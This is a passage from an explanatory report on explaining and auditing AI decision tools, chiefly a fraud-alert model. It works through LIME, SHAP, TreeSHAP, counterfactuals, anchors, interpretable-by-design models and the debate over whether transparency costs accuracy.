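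Some of what an auditor needs is outside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to material such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results. An auditor who wants to know why the example tool keeps flagging emigrants would learn more from the training data than from the formula. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders still have very limited access to such material for the most advanced AI systems.

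Even with full access to a system, an auditor needs a stated standard of fairness to judge its results. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, was unfair to Black defendants because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that an auditing tool supported both claims, each by its own definition of fairness.

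### Reasons to keep part of a tool closed

The most obvious reason for secrecy in fraud and security work is that knowing how a tool works could help people evade it. A counterfactual that helps an analyst understand an alert could also help a criminal avoid the next one. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), which guides public bodies in publishing information about their algorithms, lets them withhold technical details for this reason, but says they can often still publish how the tool fits into the wider decision. It also calls obscurity a weak defence against cyber attack, because if publishing basic information about a tool would put it at risk, the tool probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway.

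In intelligence tools, an explanation can also expose a source. If an attribution identifies one secret report as the decisive input, anyone who sees the screen learns that the report exists. The tool could instead show a general category and a reliability grade, and show the report itself only to people with permission to read it.

The personal data in similar past cases limit their use. Showing an analyst four earlier payments reveals details about four other customers, and passing those details on to the customer who complained would be worse. The bank can remove identifying details or give only totals, but an unusual case may still be recognisable without a name.

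Vendors also cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interests. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

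All of these are better reasons for withholding details from the public than from an analyst already trusted with sensitive cases. They hardly apply to calibration figures, which reveal no source and would be of little use to a criminal. For public records, the UK guidance recommends blanking out some fields, with a brief reason, rather than publishing nothing. Analysts' screens could do the same. If the bank had to conceal the address's role in the example alert, it could show "new device +0.40, high amount +0.05, withheld factor +0.30." The analyst would then know that the list was incomplete and could ask someone with access. Without the last entry, the visible reasons would add up to a score of only 0.55.

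## How do explanation methods account for a single alert?

The attributions so far for the alert were +0.40 for the new device, +0.30 for the foreign address and +0.05 for the high amount. Another common method gives +0.60, +0.50 and +0.05 for the same alert, and neither set is a mistake. In the example model, a new device adds 0.20 to the score when the address is domestic and 0.60 when it is foreign. A method that gives the device a single number must use one of these effects or combine them.

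### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some of its inputs changed.
2. Run every copy through the black box and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
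4. Fit a linear model to the scores so that errors on the closest copies count most, and keep only K inputs so that a person can read the result.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Suppose the bank runs a tiny version that uses only the alert and the three payments that differ from it in one input:

| Payment | Score | Drop from the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The alert | 0.85 | – |
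| Same, but a familiar device | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Same, but a domestic address | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Same, but a low amount | 0.80 | 0.05 |

A linear model with three inputs has four adjustable numbers, so it can match these four scores exactly. The fitted model is −0.30 + 0.60A + 0.50B + 0.05C. It matches the real model exactly for the alert and its nearest neighbours but gives absurd scores further away, where it scores an ordinary payment at −0.30 and the real model scores it at 0.10.

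LIME normally also uses more distant copies. If it used all eight possible payments and halved the weight for each changed input, the coefficients would be 0.47, 0.37 and 0.05. With equal weights for all eight, they would be 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05. The kernel width alone can therefore move the device's coefficient anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. The fit also worsens as the neighbourhood grows. With halved weights, the linear model gives the alert 0.81 instead of 0.85. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear near the case, and suggest showing users an estimate of the fit.

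Querying the black box takes most of the computing time. In 2016, using 5,000 copies to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes. LIME usually draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same alert can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

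### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the alert's score and the score of a chosen baseline. Take as the baseline a payment with a familiar device, a domestic address and a low amount, which scores 0.10. Then switch the inputs to the alert's values one at a time and record how much each switch adds. Because the order matters, the method averages over every possible order:

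| Order of switching | Device adds | Address adds | Amount adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, address, amount | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Device, amount, address | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Amount, device, address | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Address, device, amount | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Address, amount, device | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Amount, address, device | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.30** | **0.05** |

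In general, for a model with M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the alert's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the device, the sum is

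(1/3 × 0.20) + (1/6 × 0.60) + (1/6 × 0.20) + (1/3 × 0.60) = 0.40

where the four terms are for no other inputs switched, the address alone, the amount alone, and both.

The three values add up to 0.75, the gap between 0.10 and 0.85. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy; others call it additivity. Their method, SHAP, applies Shapley values to model outputs. They proved that only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties, missingness and consistency, among explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up. Missingness means that an input absent from the case gets no credit. Consistency means that an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

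The proof establishes a unique answer for each alert only after someone has decided what score the model gives when an input is "missing". Most models cannot run with a blank field, so the software has to fill it with something, and the proof does not determine what that should be.

The exact calculation needs the score for every combination of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for any black box, therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. It uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, but with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. In the example, the fit has to match the scores of the baseline and the alert exactly, and the six payments in between get equal weight. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) presents a method that chooses its sample differently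 and is more accurate than Kernel SHAP, especially with many inputs and few queries.

### Why 0.60 and 0.40 are both correct

The small LIME fit measures how far the score would fall if one input changed and the rest of the alert stayed the same. The Shapley value measures an input's share of the rise in score from the baseline to the alert. The two differ because the model adds an extra 0.40 when a new device and a foreign address occur together. Removing either input removes the whole 0.40, so the LIME fit includes the full amount in both inputs' coefficients, and its three coefficients add up to 1.15. The Shapley calculation splits the 0.40 equally, adding 0.20 to each input's value.

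An analyst who confuses the two can draw the wrong conclusion. Subtracting the address's Shapley value from the score gives 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55, which suggests the payment would still exceed the 0.50 threshold with a domestic address. The model would actually give 0.35, so the payment would not have reached the queue. The reverse mistake is to add up the LIME coefficients as if they were shares of the score.

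Software can avoid the problem by listing the combination separately. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, which separate each input's own effect from its joint effects with other inputs. For this alert, the values would be 0.20 for the device, 0.10 for the address, 0.05 for the amount and 0.40 for the device and address together. The list is longer, but the analyst can see that the combination made the payment suspicious. Thirty inputs would form 435 pairs, so a screen could show only those with the largest values.

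### TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter

Many models for tabular data, including the random forests and boosted trees common in finance, consist of decision trees. Their structure allows a shortcut called TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues also introduced. To find the score with some inputs missing, the algorithm works down each tree, following the alert's path when a branch tests a known input. If the input is missing, it follows both paths and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

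TreeSHAP avoids doing this separately for every combination, which would still take far too long, by going through each tree once and tracking what proportion of the combinations of each size reaches each leaf. For a model with M inputs and T trees, each with up to L leaves and a depth of D, the computing time grows in proportion to T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2ᴹ. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds to explain. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimated that explaining a dataset of 10,745 kidney-clinic visits with model-agnostic sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time, and over three years if interactions between inputs were included.

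TreeInterpreter, an older Python package by Ando Saabas, uses a simpler calculation. It follows the case's path through a tree and credits each input with the change in the average score at the branch that tests it. For a forest, it averages the results over all the trees. The package's PyPI page lists decision trees and forests from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, as the supported models.

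Suppose the example model is a single tree that tests the device, then the address, then the amount, and that its training data contained all eight payments equally often. The average score is 0.375 at the top of the tree, 0.575 after the new-device branch, 0.825 after the foreign-address branch and 0.85 at the end. TreeInterpreter credits 0.20 to the device, 0.25 to the address and 0.025 to the amount. A tree that tested the address first could give every payment the same score as this one does, but TreeInterpreter would then credit 0.30 to the device and 0.15 to the address, making the device the more important input instead of the address. SHAP averages over the possible orders of the inputs and credits 0.25 to the device, 0.20 to the address and 0.025 to the amount for both trees.

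Lundberg and colleagues showed that this is a general bias towards inputs that the tree tests late. The bias shrinks in a large forest whose trees test the inputs in many different orders. Analysts can still see results from Saabas's method under the SHAP name, because the shap package's "approximate" option runs it. The SHAP documentation warns that the option gives too much weight to the lower branches, but a chart on an analyst's screen probably wouldn't include this warning.

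The newest improvements to TreeSHAP make it faster without changing what it measures. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses the fact that a Shapley value is also an average over a probability p. If the address has probability p of being foreign, the new device adds an average of 0.20 + 0.40p to the example score, which averages 0.40 over all values of p from 0 to 1. For real tree models, eight well-chosen values of p are enough to calculate the Shapley value to the limits of the computer's precision. On a standard processor, the method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP for attributions and up to 58 times as fast for pairwise interactions.

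The developers of XGBoost, one of the main libraries for boosted trees, merged this code for the release after version 3.2.0. The shap package calls XGBoost's code to explain XGBoost models, so its users get the improvement without changing their own code. A bank whose explanations already take a fraction of a second will notice little difference, but showing interactions will take much less computation. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports larger speedups, of 15 to 30 times over the standard package, on very deep forests that classify text.

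### Baselines and correlated inputs

The all-zero baseline is convenient for the example, but a bank could reasonably choose another. If an analyst mostly handles customers who have just replaced their phones, the natural comparison may be a payment with a new device, a domestic address and a low amount. The device then gets no credit, because the baseline also has a new device. The table compares the earlier results with those from this baseline.

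| Method and comparison | Start | Device | Address | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-style fit, three nearest neighbours | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Shapley, all-zero baseline | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Shapley, new-device baseline | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Shapley, average of all eight payments | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| TreeInterpreter, device tested first | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
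| TreeInterpreter, address tested first | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.025 |

Every row adds up to 0.85. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless the screen also shows the starting score and what it represents. In practice, the software often averages over a set of background cases instead of using one baseline payment, and the SHAP documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 cases. Someone has to choose whether they come from all payments or only from past alerts. The software may also shrink a large set unexpectedly. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the version released in May 2026 logs a message when that happens.

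Shapley values also depend on the scale used. For XGBoost classifiers, the package by default explains the log-odds of fraud (the logarithm of the chance of fraud divided by the chance of no fraud) instead of the probability. On that scale, the alert's Shapley values against the all-zero baseline are about 2.04, 1.53 and 0.36. An analyst who knows that scores run from 0 to 1 could make little sense of being told that the device added 2.04. The package can explain probabilities, but only if the bank supplies background cases.

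Correlated inputs cause a deeper disagreement. Suppose the bank also records whether the customer's phone is on a foreign network. In the bank's data, this record always matches the address, and the model never uses it. Payments with a new device and a high amount, half of which have foreign addresses, have an average score of 0.60. That leaves another 0.25 of the alert's score to explain.

The "interventional" setting fills in a missing address by drawing it from the background cases regardless of the network. This assigns 0.25 to the address and nothing to the network. The other way is to fill in missing inputs using what the known ones reveal about them. Knowing that the phone is on a foreign network is then as informative as knowing the address, so each is assigned 0.125, even though the model ignores the network.

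*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide for newcomers, calls TreeSHAP unreliable for this reason. The criticism is fair for methods that use full conditional averages, but too strong for the usual, path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. That version only approximates such averages from the training counts in the tree, and in Wettenstein and colleagues' formula for it, an input that no tree tests gets exactly zero. But it can give different explanations for two trees that always produce the same scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the path-dependent and interventional settings give different attributions whenever inputs are correlated.

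The interventional setting is usually the better choice for an analyst who wants to know which fields the model used, because it never credits a field that the model doesn't use. However, it requires the model to score unrealistic payments, such as one with a domestic address from a phone on a foreign network. The training data may not include any such payments, so the model's scores for them may be little better than guesses. LIME has the same drawback if it changes inputs independently.

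### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual gives a changed case and its score, so it does not have to divide credit among the inputs. For this alert, either a familiar device (score 0.25) or a domestic address (0.35) would bring the score below the bank's threshold of 0.50, but a low amount (0.80) would not. A program can try every change to three inputs, but a real model has too many possible changes and needs a search.

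Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered case, y′ is the target score, and d is the distance from the original case x. The search gradually increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. It starts from several random points because it can get stuck on a poor solution. The different solutions can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

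The distance measure determines which changes count as small, and so which inputs appear in the explanation. Wachter and colleagues tested this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. The network predicted a slightly above-average result for one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With a distance that ignored the inputs' different scales, the explanation was that the same network would have predicted an exactly average result if the grade average had been 1.5 and the exam score 38.4. With a distance that allowed for how much each input normally varies, lowering only the exam score, to 34, was enough.

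Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of its usual spread that extreme values barely affect. This discourages changes to many inputs at once, but the formula needs adjusting for fraud data. If most payments come from familiar devices, the device input's median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Yes/no inputs also cause problems if the search treats them as ordinary numbers. In the law-school data, race took only the values 0 and 1, but some of the first counterfactuals set it to 0.3 or −0.4. The researchers had to fix race at each permitted value in turn and keep the closest solution.

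Despite the paper's title, its search used an optimiser that needs the network's gradients, so whoever runs it needs some access to the model's internals. A search that only queries the model can work on any model, though it may need many queries. With either search, an input that no counterfactual mentions may still have affected the score. For example, lowering the high amount alone cannot clear the alert at a threshold of 0.50, but it could at 0.82.

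### Anchors and similar cases

An anchor is a rule that is enough, or nearly enough, to fix the model's decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed the method in *Anchors*, partly because users of LIME cannot tell which other cases an explanation applies to. A rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same decision as the original case. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. The method searches for the rule with the widest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95.

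Assume again that all eight payments are equally common:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High amount | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| New device | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Foreign address | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New device and foreign address | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.125 |

The anchor is "new device and foreign address". Unlike an attribution, it shows that the two inputs work together and that the amount doesn't change the decision, though it doesn't show that the amount changed the score.

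With many inputs, the program cannot test every possible rule, so it starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing the condition that gives the rule the highest estimated precision. To save queries, it concentrates its samples on the leading rules until it can identify the best one. The samples come from a set of real cases, and the choice of set affects which rules pass. If 96% of the payments in that set came from new devices, regardless of address, "foreign address" alone would pass the 0.95 test.

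In a model of loan defaults, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less. For applicants with middling credit scores, the rule also needed a range of loan amounts. The rules use ranges because the method has to divide continuous inputs into bands, which the Alan Turing Institute lists among the method's limitations. The method may also find no rule that is precise enough.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *MAnchors* that Anchors can take several hours to produce a single explanation in some settings. Their version stores general rules from earlier cases and adapts them to similar new ones, which made it 8.74 times as fast when explaining a language model. The approach might suit a fraud queue, where many alerts resemble one another.

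*A Model Explanation System* (Turner, 2016) describes a simpler method that predates anchors and was designed with fraud analysts in mind. It scores a rule by the share of flagged cases that satisfy it minus the share of unflagged cases that do. In the example, "new device" and "foreign address" both score 0.67, and "high amount" scores zero. The basic version allows only one condition, so it would report either the device or the address, but not both. The method does most of its computation in advance. At the paper's settings, this requires 129,099 samples each of flagged and unflagged cases. Explaining a new alert then takes little more than a lookup.

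An analyst can find similar past cases without access to the model, using only records of earlier payments and a measure of similarity. Counting the inputs that differ works badly here, because a payment with a low amount and a payment with a familiar device each differ from the alert in one input, but the model scores them at 0.80 and 0.25. Comparing attributions instead of raw inputs helps, and Lundberg and colleagues use this idea to group cases. With Shapley values against the all-zero baseline, the total difference from the alert is 0.05 for the low-amount payment and 0.60 for the familiar-device payment. The analyst would then see cases that the model treats alike, though their outcomes may differ.

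### What each method needs

| Method | Data needed besides the alert | Main settings | Computing cost per alert | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Realistic values for altered copies | Number of copies, kernel width, inputs shown | Often thousands of queries | Unlimited queries |
| Kernel SHAP | A baseline or background cases | Baseline, number of samples | Many queries, multiplied by the number of background cases | Unlimited queries |
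| TreeSHAP | None, or background cases | Treatment of missing inputs, output scale | Usually a fraction of a second | The trees themselves |
| TreeInterpreter | None | Hardly any | One path down each tree | The trees, with the average score at each branch |
| Counterfactual search | Possible values of each input | Target score, distance, inputs allowed to change | A few queries for a tiny model, repeated searches for a large one | Queries, and gradients for some searches |
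| Anchors | A set of cases to sample from | Required precision, bands for numbers | Seconds to hours | Unlimited queries |
| Similar cases | Past cases with known outcomes | Measure of similarity, number shown | One search of the records | None, unless attributions measure similarity |

A bank that cannot query the model can train a readable or tree-based surrogate on past decisions and explain the surrogate instead, but the explanations are reliable only to the extent that the surrogate matches the model. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) point out in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* that the task is even harder when the investigator does not know all the model's inputs.

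Access to the score matters as well as access to the model. If the vendor supplies only "flag" or "no flag", counted as 1 or 0, the Shapley values for the alert become 0.50 for the device, 0.50 for the address and zero for the amount. These values explain the decision correctly, but the analyst can no longer see that the amount affected the score.

### Why an attribution is not a cause in the world

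All these methods explain only the model's score. Changing the device field from "new" to "familiar" lowers the example model's score by 0.60, but it doesn't make the payment any less likely to be fraudulent. If a thief steals the customer's phone and uses it to pay from abroad, the payment will score at most 0.25.

Causal terminology can obscure what these methods explain. According to the SHAP documentation, the interventional setting handles dependent inputs by the rules of causal inference. Those rules apply to how the model's output changes when someone changes its inputs, so the result doesn't explain why people commit fraud. Wachter and colleagues state that their counterfactuals use no causal model and treat inputs as independent. In reality, a customer who moves abroad may change address, phone and spending together.

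A model can also rely on inputs that have nothing to do with the outcome. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. LIME's explanation described the classifier accurately, but anyone who took it as information about atheists would have been misled.

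The same thing can happen with a readable model. Lundberg and colleagues simulated health outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index. When the relationship was not a straight line, a linear model gave weight to irrelevant inputs, which partly made up for the curve it could not fit. A perfectly faithful attribution for that model would have listed factors that had no effect on the simulated outcomes.

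Explanations are more useful for finding facts to check. Wachter and colleagues suggest that people use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, and an analyst can do the same with the alert. The device and the address are the fields to verify, since changing either one would keep the payment out of the queue. If the bank has failed to recognise the customer's old phone, the correct score is 0.25 and the alert should not have appeared. If the phone is new, the analyst still has to find out who is using it.

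## Can a model be made partly transparent by design, and does that cost accuracy?

Post-hoc methods are attempts to explain a finished model's scores. A developer who is still choosing a model can instead build in transparency, so that nobody has to reconstruct the reasons for a score afterwards. There are several ways to do this, but most leave part of the model opaque.

| Design | What a user can read | What stays opaque |
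|---|---|---|
| Additive model with a few interactions | Every term that makes up the score | Nothing, unless the terms are too many or too irregular to follow |
| Grey-box ensemble | The model that makes the predictions | Why an opaque model labelled part of the training data as it did |
| Concept-based network | The step from named concepts to the answer | How the network recognises each concept |
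| Routing between models | The answers to easy cases | The answers to hard cases |

### Additive models

An additive model works out a separate contribution for each input and adds the contributions up. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the general formula for a version that also allows pairs of inputs:

g(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each fᵢ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs. The function g puts the prediction y on a scale where the terms add up, usually log-odds for a yes/no outcome. The example fraud model already has this form, with three single-input terms and one pair term, AB. The model is fully readable once the screen displays the AB term next to the others.

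The best-known model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns its terms in stages:

1. The training software starts with the same score for every payment.
2. It fits a very small decision tree that can use only the device, and moves the scores a short way towards the right answers. It does the same with the address and then the amount, and repeats the cycle many times.
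3. It adds up all the trees that used the same input. The total is one curve for that input, or one number for each answer if the input is yes/no.
4. It keeps the curves fixed, looks for the pairs of inputs that would remove most of the remaining error, and fits a small grid of values for each pair.

Suppose the software learns from the example model's own scores, with all eight payments equally common. After stage 3, its formula would be 0.40A + 0.30B + 0.05C, which gets every score wrong by exactly 0.10. The formula still flags the right two payments at the bank's threshold of 0.50, but it would flag two too many at a threshold of 0.33. Stage 4 corrects the scores with a device-and-address term that adds 0.10 when the two inputs have the same value and subtracts 0.10 when they differ.

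The finished model and the original formula give the same result for every payment but break the alert down differently. The EBM would assign 0.40 to the device, 0.30 to the address, 0.05 to the amount and 0.10 to the pair. The original formula starts at 0.10 and adds 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.40 respectively. Both breakdowns are exact, but only the original makes it obvious that the pair pushes the payment over the threshold. Even with a fully readable model, the developer has to choose a form that makes the important facts easy for an analyst to see.

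How much the pairs matter depends on the data. Koike compared several models on six public datasets. In predicting demand for shared bikes, the typical error was 141.9 for a linear model, 99.8 for an EBM with single curves and 49.4 for an EBM with pairs. The hour of the day probably affects demand differently on working days and weekends, which single curves cannot express. On Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, adding pairs only raised the EBM's AUC from 0.928 to 0.929. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

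EBMs usually model interactions between no more than two features. If a high amount raised suspicion only when the device was new and the address was foreign, a sum of single-feature and pairwise terms could not reproduce the scores exactly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance on data dominated by such higher-order interactions but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small tables.

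Koike's main complaint is that the curves and surfaces EBMs learn can be so jagged that nobody can check them against what experts know. BAM, the alternative in the paper, adds up a limited number of surfaces, each with a single smooth hill or valley. With 15 surfaces, its error on the bike data was 66.0, between those of the two EBMs. On the income data, its AUC was 0.912, only slightly better than a linear model's 0.907. Making an additive model easier to read can therefore make it less accurate.

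### Grey-box ensembles

A bank knows the truth about the payments its analysts investigated, but has no confirmed outcome for most of the rest. Pintelas, Livieris and Pintelas (2020), in *A Grey-Box Ensemble Model Exploiting Black-Box Accuracy and White-Box Intrinsic Interpretability*, propose a method for data like this, with few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones:

1. Train an opaque model on the labelled cases.
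2. Let it label the unlabelled cases, and keep only the labels it gives with high confidence.
3. Add those cases to the training data, retrain the opaque model, and repeat until a stopping rule applies.
4. Train a readable model on the enlarged data and use it for all predictions.

In *Grey-Box Model*, the 2016 paper from the opening section, Grau, Sengupta and colleagues kept the uncertain labels too. Pintelas and colleagues drop them so that the readable model learns from fewer mistakes, but this leaves a smaller training set.

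The tests used two datasets of school results, two from finance and two on breast cancer. They treated between 10% and 50% of the training cases as labelled and combined two readable models with three opaque ones. The grey-box version beat the readable model in most comparisons, mainly when no more than 30% of the training cases had labels. With 40% or 50% labelled, the two were often about level, and on one of the cancer datasets the readable model sometimes won. The opaque model was clearly better than the grey box on the school results, worse on Australian credit applications and similar on the other three datasets. So the method helps most when few cases have confirmed outcomes, though a very small labelled set can also leave the opaque model too inaccurate to train the readable one well.

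A user can follow every prediction the final model makes, but cannot find out why the opaque model assigned the labels used to train it. If the opaque model confidently labelled every recent emigrant's payment as fraud, the final model would learn a clear rule from wrong labels. A bank using this design should record which labels came from investigations and which from the opaque model, and test the final model only on those from investigations.

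The paper's example also shows why readable rules need checking. One of the cancer datasets covers 64 patients and 52 healthy people, and its grey-box model was a small decision tree. One branch classes people over 37 with low insulin resistance and a glucose level above 91.5 as probably patients. Normal fasting glucose goes up to about 99 milligrams per decilitre, so this rule would class many healthy people as ill. A doctor could spot the fault by reading the tree, but it would be much harder to spot in the opaque model.

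### Concept-based networks

Neither design works directly on a photograph, because the inputs are pixels and no single pixel means anything. A concept-based network puts a layer of named concepts in between. To recognise missile sites in satellite images, for example, developers might proceed like this:

1. Choose concepts that analysts already use, such as "launch rail", "camouflage net" and "fresh vehicle tracks", and mark them on the training images.
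2. Train a neural network to predict which concepts are present in an image.
3. Train a readable classifier, such as a short rule list, to get from the concepts to the answer.

If the tool reports a launch rail, an analyst can look at the picture, decide that the object is a crane, and correct the entry. The classifier then gives a new answer, and its reasoning is visible throughout. But the analyst still cannot see how the network identifies launch rails. It may have learned to respond to something that often appears near them, such as a type of fence.

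Errors in the opaque part also carry over to the rule. Suppose the rule needs all three concepts to be right, and the network gets each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all three will be right in only 0.95³, or about 86%, of images. In the other 14%, even a perfect rule would have at least one wrong input.

Greybox XAI, the image classifier by Bennetot and colleagues, follows this plan, taking its concepts from a knowledge base. The developers train a logistic regression on the knowledge base's terms, separately train a network to turn images into the same terms, and then join the two. Training them separately ties the network to terms that people already understand, but the system will have difficulty recognising a category that depends on something outside the knowledge base.

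*Grey-Box Techniques* covers the reverse situation, in which a network already exists and nobody gave it concepts to learn. It treats the network as two functions:

activation = f_low(input)
output = f_high(activation)

After replacing f_high with a readable model, the developer still has to work out what the activations mean. One technique groups inputs that produce similar activations. Another compares two inputs from one class with one from a different class, and looks for activations that only the first two share. A third searches for inputs that would make a given activation strong. All three give the analyst examples to interpret, so the names of the concepts are guesses, whereas in the ordinary design they come from the training labels.

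### Routing between models

A developer can also use an opaque model only for cases that a readable model handles poorly. The developer trains both models, tests the readable one on new cases to find where it is reliable, and sets a rule that sends all other cases to the opaque one. The rule should itself be readable, and the screen should show which model produced each answer.

The share of cases that the readable model handles can be a misleading measure of openness. Suppose the bank uses a simple rule to clear every payment from a familiar device and sends the rest to the example model. The rule correctly clears four of the eight possible payments, since the model would score none of them above 0.25. The model scores the other four and flags two. Half of the possible payments now have a readable reason, but every alert in the analyst's queue still comes from the black box. A rule that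 sent payments with both a new device and a foreign address straight to review would be far more useful to analysts, and a larger model could then search the remaining payments for less obvious frauds.

Overall accuracy can hide the same problem. If a readable model gets 99% of 9,000 easy cases right and an opaque one gets 90% of 1,000 hard cases right, the combined system is right 98.1% of the time. It makes 190 mistakes, and 100 of them are in the hard cases, where nobody can read the model's reasons.

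### The argument over accuracy

All four designs are based on the assumption that transparency might reduce accuracy; otherwise, developers would use a small decision tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed that assumption in an influential 2019 paper on high-stakes decisions. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) sets out Rudin's case before criticising it.

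Rudin argues that readable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones on most real problems if developers study the data, find out what drives the outcome and turn it into meaningful inputs. A readable model can also use the hidden patterns that opaque models are often praised for finding, once someone has identified them, and some of those patterns are just accidents of the training data. Rudin considers post-hoc explanations unreliable, so a developer who accepts a black box gives up a reliable account of how the model works and may gain no accuracy in return.

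A more general argument concerns what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, all the models that perform about equally well on a task. If the set is large, it probably includes a simple model. In the bank's task, for example, the example formula, the additive formula without the pair and the rule "new device and foreign address" all flag the same two payments at a threshold of 0.50. If the bank needs only a decision, it could use the rule and lose nothing. The rule wouldn't help it rank the alerts, though, because it treats scores of 0.80 and 0.85 alike.

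Some real cases support Rudin's position. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* mentions a loan-default model that ordinary bank customers could understand and that was just under 1% less accurate than its opaque equivalent. It also reports that COMPAS, a reoffending risk score whose formula is secret, is no more accurate than a simple model based on age and criminal history.

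Crook and colleagues reply that Rudin has not shown that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. Even where a simple model exists, finding it may take too long, because searching for an optimal decision tree becomes unmanageable as problems grow. Decision trees, like the maintenance rules in the opening section, are also readable only when they are small.

They also think some hidden patterns are out of reach for simple models. Researchers spent decades designing inputs by hand for image recognition and language, and the results were poor until deep networks learned their own. Almost anyone can recognise a face, but nobody can describe in terms of pixels how they do it. In such fields, people don't know how to follow the advice to build better inputs.

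Crook and colleagues claim a trade-off only for "some real-world tasks", and Rudin's claim is about most of them, so both could be true. Their more useful point is that Rudin compares a readable model that experts have spent months refining with a black box that someone has explained in an afternoon. Given the same months, a team could also investigate the black box thoroughly. Crook and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off among performance, explainability and development time, in which extra time can improve both performance and explainability.

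### Results on tabular data

Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared readable and opaque models on 90 datasets with yes/no outcomes. For each dataset, they compared the best opaque model with the best of three readable models, limited to seven rules, nodes or coefficients. The opaque model had the higher F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, on 62 datasets (69%). The readable model did at least as well on the other 31%. These figures contradict INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the study, which says that a readable model could replace an opaque one with no loss of accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets.

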